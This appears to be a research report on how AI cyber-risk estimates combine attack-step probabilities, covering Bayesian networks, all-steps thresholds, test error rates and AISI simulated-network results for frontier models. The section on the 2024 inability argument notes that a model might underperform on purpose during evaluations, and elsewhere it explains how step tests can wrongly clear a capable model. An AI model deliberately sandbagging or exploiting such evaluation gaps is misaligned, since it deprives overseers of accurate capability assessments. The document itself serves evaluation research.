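The ransomware model for smaller firms is the only one that used both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as large. If the other eight models have the same gap, they considerably understate the effect of AI, mostly by underestimating the number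 of attacks and the damage they cause rather than the chance that each one succeeds.

The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the no-AI figure, apparently because they overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also left out defenders' responses and assumed that attackers could get around a model's safeguards.

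### Conditioning on the previous step only

SaferAI's calculation follows the chain rule, except that the researchers asked experts to condition each step only on the one before, not on all the earlier ones. They argue that the two approaches are equivalent because failure at any step makes overall success impossible.

That argument is incomplete. In the running example, too, failure at any step ends the attempt, yet the two calculations differ.

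| Step | Given success at all earlier steps | Given success at the previous step only |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2. Initial access | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 3. Persistence | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 4. Movement through the network | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 5. Action on the objective | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Product | 0.373 | 0.297 |

The shortcut discards evidence about the target. Knowing only that step 3 succeeded raises the probability that the target is easy from 0.50 to 0.59, but knowing that all of the first three steps succeeded raises it to 0.70. The resulting estimate of 0.297 is more accurate than the independent product, but still a fifth too low.

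Whether the error arises depends on what "success at step 3" means. If an attacker can succeed at step 3 only after succeeding at steps 1 and 2, knowing the result of step 3 is enough, and the shortcut is exact. The figures in the right-hand column assume that evaluators judge each step separately. For example, they might test persistence on a machine to which they have already given the system access, and success there does not imply that the system could have got in by itself.

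The researchers also note that their steps need not follow the order of the attack. The full chain rule gives the same answer in any order, but the shortcut may not when evaluators judge the steps separately. Taking the running example's steps in the order 1, 4, 5, 3, 2 changes the result from 0.297 to 0.320.

SaferAI's experts may have avoided the problem without noticing. Someone asked about lateral movement after a successful privilege escalation will probably picture an attack that has succeeded at every step so far. Murray and colleagues, describing the general method, say the estimates are conditional on success at "previous steps", in the plural. If the experts assumed that all the earlier steps had succeeded, multiplying their answers is correct. Future studies could remove the doubt by listing all the earlier successes in each question.

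### What a benchmark score leaves out

SaferAI's researchers point out that the benchmark nodes account for some of the dependence between steps. They are right about dependence that comes from the AI system's skill. In the earlier example of a weak and a strong model, a benchmark score that showed which model was in use would remove the error caused by multiplying average scores.

Once the score is known, however, it is the same for every target, so it cannot be used to tell which targets are easy. All five step averages in the running example could come from a single AI system with one fixed score, and their product would still be 0.194. Getting the correct 0.373 requires information about the targets. In SaferAI's networks, only the experts can supply that information, by reasoning that an attack that has succeeded at every earlier step is probably against a weak target. For step 5 of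 the running example, they would have to raise their estimate from 0.50 to 0.76. If Yudkowsky is right that people adjust too little for successes they only imagine, their estimates will tend to be too low.

Defining the scenarios narrowly reduces the problem. For instance, the model of ransomware against smaller firms covers companies with 75 to 250 employees and fairly basic security, so differences between small and large firms cannot distort it. But some firms of that size are still much better defended than others, and attackers vary within each level of ability.

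Murray and colleagues' method also lets an analyst add a node for a shared cause or, when the cause is unclear, use a copula, a function that links several probabilities without changing the average of each. Their cyber models are simpler. They also leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues expect easier attacks to attract more people. If AI raised both the chance of success and the number of attackers by half, expected losses would more than double, even if the damage per attack stayed the same.

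The simplifications limit what the finished network can be used to estimate. SaferAI's researchers note that it gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but not the chance of success at one tactic given the result at another. The six-node network for the running example can be used to estimate both, because it has a node for what the steps share.

### Berkeley's proposal for risk thresholds

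In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to set limits on the cyber risk from AI. They object that AI companies' thresholds usually have a strict cut-off and rely on undefined terms such as "meaningful" help to an attacker. They would divide a threshold into variables that evaluators can measure and connect these in a network. They would then estimate the probability that AI has crossed the threshold, and update the estimate as new test results and incident reports come in.

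Their example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The illustrative network includes the AI system's command of language on the attackers' side and email filters on the defenders' side, and its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The researchers also collected evidence that could inform such a network. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked a link in messages that AI had researched and written automatically. The rate was about the same for messages by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of phishing messages without wrongly flagging any legitimate ones.

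Suppose a filter misses 2.75% of messages, and people would click on 54% of all messages if none were filtered. Multiplying these rates suggests that 1.5% of messages succeed. Now suppose half the messages are very convincing, and that the filter misses 5% of these and people would click on 90%. For the other half, the figures are 0.5% and 18%. The averages are unchanged, but 2.3% of messages succeed, about 50% more than the product suggests. A Bayesian network could capture this with a node for how convincing the message is, with arrows to both the filter and the reader.

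Jackson and colleagues suggest starting from expert opinion and giving it the weight of a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert puts a step's chance of success at 0.6 and the analyst gives this estimate the weight of ten trials. If evaluators then see 8 successes in 20 trials, the updated estimate is (6 + 8) / (10 + 20), or 0.47. The trials should count fully only if they resemble real attacks. Twenty trials on an easy proxy task would make the estimate look better supported while moving it in the wrong direction.

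The proposal is a research plan, and it acknowledges several obstacles. There is little data on AI-enabled attacks, and experts disagree about how serious some of the threats are. Many of the baselines come from reports by security companies, which may exaggerate threats to sell their products. Someone would also have to keep revising the network's structure as attackers and defenders changed their methods. Above all, there is still no standard way to turn an evaluation result into a probability, the step on which SaferAI's two groups of experts disagreed.

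Such a network is also hard to check because there is no record of AI systems crossing an intolerable threshold. The Berkeley researchers suggest several partial tests, such as seeing whether the network matches established descriptions of attacks and whether it would have predicted later incidents from earlier data. They add that even a perfect estimate would not determine how much risk is acceptable, which is for society to decide.

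Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation usually needs a lot of historical data. This overstates the difference, since SaferAI used Monte Carlo sampling inside its Bayesian networks, with ranges from experts instead of historical records. Both methods can run on very little data, but neither can make up for weak inputs.

### Do the numbers give false precision?

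A common objection to these models is that they turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. A reader who sees a pathway probability of 0.373 may not realise that it rests on someone's impression of what a puzzle score means for a criminal gang. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical risk threshold for a similar reason.

Jackson and colleagues answer that a network can give a range of values for each variable, which guards against placing too much confidence in a single figure. But ranges help only if they are wide enough. The simulated experts in SaferAI's study agreed more than the human experts did, possibly because the five invented backgrounds were too similar, so their combined range may be too narrow. The ranges also don't account for errors in the network's structure. In the running example, conditioning only on the previous step gives 0.297 instead of 0.373 even if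 every input is right, so wider input ranges would not reveal the mistake.

In reply to the objection, SaferAI argues that published numbers, unlike verbal ratings, let experts find out exactly where they disagree. The malware study supports this. Two groups gave estimates of about 60% and 33%, which exposed a dispute that might have stayed hidden if both had just called AI "helpful". They disagreed over whether security puzzles resemble real attacks, and researchers can investigate that question, for example by measuring how much AI helps people with realistic tasks.

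Explicit numbers also make errors easier to catch. To test their review process, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, who might have missed subtler errors, but a reviewer could hardly have made the same objections to a model with each step rated "medium".

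## What follows when a model passes, or fails, a threshold on every step?

Passing a test on every step shows that a model can do each step at the required rate, but not that it can do them all in one attempt. Failing one test shows at most that the pathway succeeds less often than the rate required for that step. A capable model can also fail one test in five by chance.

### A weakest link with a pass mark

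A model's scores all reach the threshold exactly when its lowest score does. An all-steps threshold is therefore the weakest-link rule, except that it gives a yes or no instead of a probability.

The running example passes with the threshold at 0.5 and fails with it at 0.6, but moving the threshold does not change the attacks. In the version with easy and hard targets, 37% of all attempts and 73% of attempts on easy targets succeed at either threshold. An evaluator would therefore be wrong to take the failure at 0.6 as proof that the pathway was out of reach.

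If the step probabilities are known exactly, the Fréchet bounds limit the pathway probability under either verdict. A model that fails at a threshold of m has a pathway probability below m. For a model that passes on all five steps, the guaranteed minimum depends heavily on the threshold.

| Mark on each of five steps | Lowest possible pathway probability after a pass | Lowest possible if step outcomes are associated |
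|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Showing that a pathway is within reach therefore requires a different threshold from ruling it out. To show that it is within reach, an evaluator needs a threshold of about 0.9 on every step. An evaluator who wants to rule it out, and will tolerate a success rate of 1%, has to find a necessary step where the model succeeds less than 1% of the time.

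### How often five tests give the wrong verdict

Real tests also give wrong results. If a model's true success rate reaches the threshold on all five steps of a pathway, but it passes each step's test only 90% of the time, it passes all five tests 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Better tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. If each test wrongly fails the model 5% of the time, the model still fails at least one of the five 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of the time.

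Errors are often related because a broken tool or a poor prompt can lower a model's score on every test. The table shows how this changes both figures. In the third row, half of each test's errors come from a fault that makes the model fail all five tests, and the rest are independent.

| How the errors are related | Capable model passes all five (10% error per test) | At least one false report of inability (5% error per test) |
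|---|---|---|
| As little overlap as possible | 50% | 25% |
| Independent | 59% | 23% |
| Half from a shared fault | 72% | 14% |
| Complete overlap | 90% | 5% |

Shared errors make it less common to wrongly conclude that a model is incapable, but they make that mistake much harder to notice. If each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a capable model, the model fails all five about three times in ten million. If the errors overlap completely, it fails all five one time in 20, and the matching results look like strong evidence that it is incapable.

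The opposite mistake is to pass a model that falls short. If it falls short on one step and has a 5% chance of passing that test by luck, it passes all five at most 5% of the time. A model that falls short on every step would need five lucky passes, which is very unlikely unless they have a common cause, such as the answers to all the tests having leaked into its training data.

More runs help only when a model is clearly above or below the threshold. Suppose evaluators run each step of the running example ten times and require five successes. All five true probabilities are at least 0.5, but the model passes every step only 52% of the time. With 100 runs per step and 50 successes required, that rises only to 53%, because the true probability for step 5 is exactly 0.5.

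### Which claim needs a correction

In an intersection-union test, something passes only if it passes every part. American standards for upholstery fabric, for example, set nine requirements, covering strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, showed that a buyer can test each requirement with a 5% risk of wrongly passing it, accept the fabric only if it passes all nine, and still have at most a 5% risk of accepting bad fabric.

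If the fabric is bad, it falls short on at least one requirement, say fire resistance. The buyer accepts it only if it passes every test, including the fire test, which it has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance of accepting bad fabric is therefore at most 5%, even if the tests aren't independent. That chance is highest when the fabric only just fails one requirement and easily meets the others.

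The same reasoning applies to the claim that a model reaches the threshold on every step. If evaluators test each step at a 5% error rate, the chance of wrongly making the claim is at most 5%, however many steps there are.

By contrast, any one of the tests can produce the claim that a model falls short on some step, so five tests give five chances of a false result. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. In *Controlling the Alpha Risk of Multiple Equivalence Tests*, Dobson and Murphy (2022) give an example with five tests and an overall limit of 5%, so each test gets 1%. For a capable model, this lowers the chance of at least one false report of inability to 4.9% if the errors are independent. The 5% limit holds even if the errors are dependent, but the correction is stricter than necessary when they overlap heavily.

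The correction requires more test runs. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and evaluators report inability at a step only if the model never succeeds. They need 29 failures in a row to keep the error rate at 5%, and 44 to keep it at 1%. Over five steps, the correction raises the total from 145 runs to 220. Evaluators can avoid the correction by naming one step in advance and basing the claim on that step alone. Picking the lowest-scoring step afterwards doesn't avoid it, because the lowest measured score tends to be too low.

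Showing that a model passes the threshold on every step requires tests that rarely fail a capable model. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) works out a similar requirement for experiments at Spotify, where a change to the app might have to increase music listening without reducing podcast listening by more than a set amount. When several such limits all have to hold, each test can keep its usual rate of false passes, but it has to miss good changes less often. For five tests together to detect a good change 80% of the time, each has to detect it 96% of the time. Similarly, evaluators who want a 90% chance of recognising a capable model on all five steps need tests that it passes 98% of the time.

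A developer who argues that a model is safe because it failed at least one step therefore has to correct for multiple tests, but an outside critic who argues that the model can do every step does not need to.

### What examiners have found

Education researchers have studied the same choice for decades. A conjunctive rule requires a student to pass every part of an exam, just as an all-steps threshold requires a model to pass every step. A compensatory rule lets strong parts offset weak ones, usually by averaging the scores.

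Requiring a pass on every step can give very different results from requiring an overall pass mark. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 trainee surgeons took an exam with eight stations. Nine reached the overall pass mark, including all seven senior trainees, but only one trainee passed every station. At least six of the seven senior trainees would have failed if they had needed to pass every station.

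Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, measured how often each rule gives the wrong result. The study used results from first-year psychology students in Rotterdam to simulate students' true abilities and test scores. It varied the number of tests, their reliability, the correlations between them and the number of retakes allowed. Grades ran from 1 to 10. The table gives averages over all the conditions.

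| Rule | All students misclassified | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 62% |
| At least 5.5 on every test | 24% | 31% | 21% |
| Average of 6.5 | 23% | 5% | 44% |
| At least 6.5 on every test | 10% | 42% | 7% |

Conjunctive rules failed far more qualified students than compensatory rules did, but passed far fewer unqualified ones. The compensatory rule makes fewer mistakes in total when the pass mark is low, because most students truly qualify, and the conjunctive rule makes fewer when the mark is high, because few students qualify on every test. Adding tests increased the share of qualified students whom the conjunctive rule failed.

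These figures measure each rule against its own standard. Under the averaging rule, a student counts as qualified if their true average is high enough, even if they are very weak in one subject. An attack pathway has a conjunctive standard, because doing well on the early steps can't make up for a necessary step that always fails.

Evaluators still have reason to consider a model's strong scores when it fails a step. Yocarini cites a 1962 result by the psychometrician Frederic Lord that if the true standard is to reach the mark on every part, but the tests contain errors, the best rule still lets strong scores partly make up for weak ones. For example, suppose half of the models under test are capable and pass each test 90% of the time, while the others are weak at everything and pass each test 30% of the time. An all-steps threshold would fail a model that passes four tests out of five,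 but that model is 92% likely to be capable, because its four passes are evidence that the failure was bad luck.

This depends on the steps sharing a skill. If the other half of the models are instead weak at only one step and match the capable models on the rest, a model with four passes is only 38% likely to be capable. Compensation is therefore reasonable between two coding steps, but risky between a coding step and one that relies on deceiving people.

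Failing an exam can also be poor evidence that a candidate is below the standard when most candidates are good. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written papers and a practical exam. Each part was fairly reliable, but the researchers estimated that only 36% of the students who failed were truly below the standard. Only 2.3% of all the students were below it, so a small error rate among the qualified students produced more failures than there were among the unqualified ones.

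Evaluators of leading AI models may now be in a similar position. Suppose 80% of the models they test are capable, and that a capable model passes all five step tests 59% of the time and an incapable one 5% of the time. Then 63% of the models that fail would be capable.

Retakes reduce false failures but increase false passes. The Heidelberg students could retake each part twice, and Möltner and colleagues estimated that more than half of the unqualified students would eventually pass if they learned nothing between attempts. That is a serious fault in a medical exam, where the danger is passing someone who should fail. When evaluators are looking for dangerous abilities, the worse mistake is usually to fail a model that should pass, so retakes are more attractive. Repeating a test doesn't help if the same broken tool causes both failures, but if the errors are independent, repeating each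 failed test once reduces a 5% rate of false failure to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false failure in five tests from 23% to about 1%.

### The inability argument of 2024

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues, including researchers from the UK institute, wrote a safety case template that used an all-steps threshold in reverse, to argue that a model is safe to release because it could not do enough harm even without safeguards. They called this inability argument the simplest and best understood kind of safety argument, and developers then relied on it for most of their systems.

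Their worked example asks whether a model could help someone without technical training find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It uses two sets of security puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. To set the pass mark, evaluators measure how well a "cybersecurity apprentice" does with only an internet search. They then check whether the untrained person does as well with the model's help. If the model falls short on either set, the argument is that this risk is of no concern.

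An argument that clears a model if it fails either set of puzzles needs a correction. If each set wrongly indicates inability 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the argument wrongly clears a capable model about 10% of the time. The template also notes that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly. If a model must pass every step to count as capable, they could get the same result just by adding tests. A capable model that passes each test 90% of the time passes all of five tests 59% of the time, but all of ten only 35% of the time.

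Goemans and colleagues listed other ways the argument could fail. Evaluators might not try hard enough to get the model's best performance, or the model might underperform on purpose. Attackers might have better training data than the evaluators do. Setting the thresholds conservatively low leaves some room for such errors. The list of attacks could also be incomplete, since nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet. To handle new kinds of attack, they proposed monitoring after release and a procedure for taking the model offline, though they accepted that a developer can't effectively recall a model once it has published the weights.

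The template treats each claim as either true or false. Its authors suggested adding probabilities in future work, which could make a considerable difference. If an argument needs six claims and each is 95% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is only about 74%.

### Three necessary skills at OpenAI

OpenAI's more recent rule for cyber risk also requires several abilities at once. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has a High level and a Critical level. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

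OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model from the winter of 2025–26, explains how the company tested for this. OpenAI reviewed past incidents that caused severe harm by either route and found that each required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It matches each of these three skills to one benchmark. Because the benchmarks are easier than real attacks in several ways, OpenAI considers excelling on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

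The three benchmarks use different rules for success, so a common pass mark would mean something different on each. On competition-style security puzzles, OpenAI reports pass@12, which counts a puzzle as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 tries. On CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in real web applications, it reports the success rate for a single try. On its simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try at every task would score about 72% on the puzzles and 10% on CVE-Bench, and would pass about 81% of the network scenarios.

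OpenAI reports the share of network scenarios a model passes and does not require it to pass them all. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 11, one fewer than the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It failed two that the older model had passed, and it solved one that the older model had failed, using a route the designers had not intended. A single pass or failure is weak evidence here. Even a model that fails 16 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 17%, using a 95% confidence limit.

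GPT-5.2-Codex was OpenAI's strongest cyber model so far, but it fell short on consistency. The company's safety advisers and leaders considered the results with other information and decided that it had not reached High. Tests by Irregular, a security company, supported their caution about adding up separate skills. The model solved 79% of challenges on network attacks, 80% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 49% on evading detection. It would have passed a 40% threshold on every step, but it solved none of the challenges in Irregular's separate benchmark of multi-stage attacks.

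OpenAI's use of three necessary skills assumes that future attacks will require the same skills as past ones. It is also less reliable when attackers have skills of their own, because they may be able to do the step the model fails and need its help only with the rest.

In the same system card, one shortfall helped to keep GPT-5.2-Codex below High in cybersecurity, but a shortfall in biology did not have the same effect. The model beat the typical expert on questions about virology experiments but scored below the typical expert's 42% on another test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI classed it as High in biology anyway and applied the matching safeguards, as it had for earlier models in the series.

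### When a developer can no longer rule a capability out

Evaluators mainly guard against false alarms if they count a model as below a threshold until it has shown every required skill, and against missed dangers if they count it as above the threshold until they can show that it lacks one.

OpenAI moved towards the second approach as scores rose. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, it reported that its models' score on security puzzles had gone from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level.

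Later that year, while GPT-6 Astra was in development, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it had. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A model that fails one of these conditions can therefore still be Critical.

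OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked the ability, so it had to argue that its safeguards were strong enough. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it improved the safeguards, and at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests that attempted to get round its restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on 3 September.

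A comparison by Jackson and colleagues shows that other companies' thresholds also differ in whether they join abilities with "and" or "or". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to a model that can greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, and gives three examples joined by "or": finding new chains of exploits, writing complex malware, and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Amazon's threshold describes a model that both helps a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automates their exploitation. A model that could only write complex malware might cross Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's.

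Under Google DeepMind's version 3.0, which doesn't use a list, a model crosses the threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. None of the three definitions includes a pass mark, so someone still has to decide which test results would count as crossing the threshold. Google DeepMind's definition is the closest to what a decision-maker wants to know, but step tests measure it least directly.

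### Reading a level off a difficulty curve

Evaluators can also give each skill a level instead of a pass or fail. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes one way to do this. Evaluators group tasks by difficulty, run each task several times, and plot the success rate at each difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100% and falls towards zero as the tasks get harder. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset success rate, such as 10%.

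Suppose a model succeeds on 95%, 80%, 45%, 12% and 2% of attempts at difficulty levels 1 to 5. If we connect these points with straight lines, the resulting curve crosses 10% at level 4.2. If the evaluators had chosen 50%, as METR does for its main time horizon, the same results would give level 2.9. The method uses more of the data than a single pass mark does, but evaluators still have to choose the success rate, and that choice can affect the resulting level as much as the model's performance does.

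Irregular then compares the levels with what an attack requires. Each threat may have several sets of minimum levels, and a model poses the threat if it meets every requirement in any one set. For autonomous attacks on large company networks, a model that can only write deceptive messages is irrelevant, but adding basic skills in exploiting flaws and moving through a network changes the risk greatly. The method resembles an attack tree, with an AND gate for each set and an OR gate joining them. Using several sets avoids ruling out a threat because the model fails at a step that another route doesn't need.

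Analysts have to determine the sets separately from the tests. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends working out in advance which tools, skills and resources an attack needs, and how capable different attackers are. If the analysts leave out a set, a model could pose the threat without meeting any of the requirements they listed.

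Reading the curve at 10% is a cautious way to find what a model can occasionally do at one step, but it is much less informative about a sequence. A model that only just meets five requirements succeeds at each about 10% of the time, so it would complete all five about once in 100,000 attempts if the steps were independent, and at most about once in ten if they were not. To have a 10% chance of completing five independent steps, the model would have to succeed at each about 63% of the time.

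## How close have combined step scores come to measured whole-pathway results?

Few studies have measured success on both the individual steps and the whole pathway. In a trial of novices in a biology laboratory, participants completed all the core tasks several times as often as predicted by multiplying the tasks' success rates, which assumes the tasks are independent. For AISI's simulated network attack, the prediction depends mostly on how an analyst calculates the step success rate. The same ten runs can give a predicted completion rate of six in a million or 37%, and the measured rate was 30%.

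### Ten runs at a 32-step attack

The simulation is The Last Ones, a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The AI system starts with access to the network, so the results don't measure how hard it is to get in. There are no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a failed attempt uses up only time and tokens.

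In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solutions. Anthropic's model finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

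Using 22/32, or 0.69, as the probability of success at each step greatly underestimates whole-pathway success, because it counts steps that a run never reached as failures. A run that gets stuck at step 19 has failed at one step, but this method counts 14 failures. Raising 22/32 to the 32nd power gives an estimate of about 6 in a million.

The error also depends on how many parts the evaluators divide the attack into. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. If a model completed the same share of milestones as of steps, the same mistaken method would give an estimate of 3%.

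A better step success rate divides the steps completed by the steps tried. The ten runs completed about 220 steps in total. If each of the seven failed runs stopped at a step it could not finish, the ten runs tried about 227 steps. The rate is then 220/227, or 0.969, and raising it to the 32nd power gives an estimated 0.37 chance of completing all 32 steps.

That is close to the measured 30%, but the finished runs helped set the rate, so it is not a successful forecast. If AISI calculated a separate rate for each step among the runs that reached it, the product of those rates would always equal the measured whole-pathway rate, here 30%. Using a single pooled rate tests only whether the steps are about equally hard.

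### Where the failed runs stopped

The failed runs suggest that the steps are not equally hard. If every step had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be 0.963 for 30% of runs to finish. The average run would then complete about 18 steps, and the average failed run would complete 12.4. The measured averages were 22 steps for all runs and 17.7 for failed runs.

The same pattern appears in newer results from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, finished 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best American models finished 6 and 7 of 10. In the table, we assume that the published average of 28.5 steps for leading American models belongs to those two.

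| Model | Runs completed | Average steps, all runs | Completion rate implied by steps tried | Average steps, failed runs | Failed-run average if all steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 | 37% | 17.7 | 12.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 19% | 15.3 | 9.8 |
| Two leading American models | 13 of 20 | 28.5 | 68% | 22.0 | 14.4 |

In all three rows, failed runs got further than equally hard steps would predict. Each gap is about 1.6 to 2.2 standard errors, so any one of them could be luck, but all three are in the same direction. The implied completion rates are also all slightly too high. Harder late steps would explain this, because more runs try the early steps, which therefore dominate the pooled rate.

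A single hard step could produce the April result. If every run completed the first 18 steps, step 19 succeeded 30% of the time, and no later step failed, 30% of runs would finish all 32 steps and the average run would complete 0.3 × 32 + 0.7 × 18 = 22.2 steps.

Some independent evidence suggests that the later steps are harder. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which introduced the simulation, the best run completed 22 steps. Those steps accounted for roughly 6 of the 14 hours that the researchers estimated at the time an expert would need for the whole attack. On average, an expert would therefore need about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes for each of the last ten.

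Differences between runs are a weaker explanation. A run that makes a good early decision might do better than others at every later step. But if each run has its own fixed chance of success per step, failures are at least as likely early as late, so failed runs should average no more than 15.5 steps. Mythos Preview's failed runs averaged slightly more than that, and those of the leading American models averaged 22. Each group had only seven failed runs, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

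Runs could also differ in speed. AISI stopped each one after 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so some of the failed runs may have been slow rather than stuck. In that case, the probability of completing their last step was not fixed, because it depended on how many tokens were left after the earlier steps.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a similar uncertainty about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the progress curves cannot show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

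### What ten attempts cannot show

The 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate is 7% to 65% for a result of 3 in 10, and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The completion counts alone are weak evidence that the later version of Mythos Preview improved on the first, because a gap of three or more completions in either direction would occur about 37% of the time even if the later version were no better.

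All ten runs also attack the same network, so they show only how results vary between runs on that network. More runs on it would not reveal dependence between steps that comes from a mix of easy and hard targets.

### Predicting the attack from single tasks

AISI also tests models on separate security puzzles. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert-level ones. Predicting success on the 32-step attack from that score requires knowing how many of the steps are equally hard. If the steps are independent and the rest are certain to succeed, the predicted success rate is 73% with one step that hard, 28% with four, 4% with ten, and 0.004% with all 32.

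Assuming four hard steps nearly reproduces the measured 30%, but four was chosen to fit that result. Other models offer a limited check. On the hardest set of puzzles, Digital Today reports average scores of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reports 52.4% for GPT-5.4. At those rates, four steps would give completion rates of 26% for GPT-5.5, 22% for Mythos Preview and 8% for GPT-5.4. In the first reported tests of each model, GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs, Mythos Preview finished 3 and GPT-5.4 finished none. Three or five hard steps would fit these results about as well. The estimates also assume that the steps resemble the puzzles, which nobody has shown.

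Choosing different puzzles gives a very different forecast. AISI has six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same once AISI removed a tight token limit on one of them. Multiplying these scores, or taking the lowest, predicts that both models would almost always complete the attack. But in the same report, GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 runs and the later Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Each puzzle is self-contained and tests a narrow skill, even if it takes a long time, and together the puzzles cover only some of the skills that an attack needs.

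Models with similar single-task scores can also get different distances through the attack. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's single tasks at all four difficulty levels, but on the network it averaged 11 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. A formula that used only the single-task scores would give both models about the same estimate. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than single tasks.

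Kimi K3's results show how an all-steps threshold can wrongly rule out success on a whole pathway. On ExploitBench, which tests models on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never reached the top tier in 41 tasks, while leading models reached it in 20 on average. An evaluator who treated that tier as a necessary step would have predicted that Kimi K3 could not complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, yet it did so once in ten runs. The simulated network evidently did not require exploits of that kind.

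A failed whole-pathway test can be equally uninformative about later steps. The first version of Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure does not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The later version finished 3 of 10 runs.

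### When a model always succeeds or always fails

AISI's results on Zero Energy are too one-sided to be useful for comparing the methods. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before a fault in the test infrastructure stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 74%. Every step the attack requires must succeed at least that often. But when every step is close to certain, the independent product, the chain rule and the weakest-link rule give nearly the same answer, so these successes do little to distinguish between them. Sol's failures are no more useful, because either one impossible step or many difficult ones can produce zero completions.

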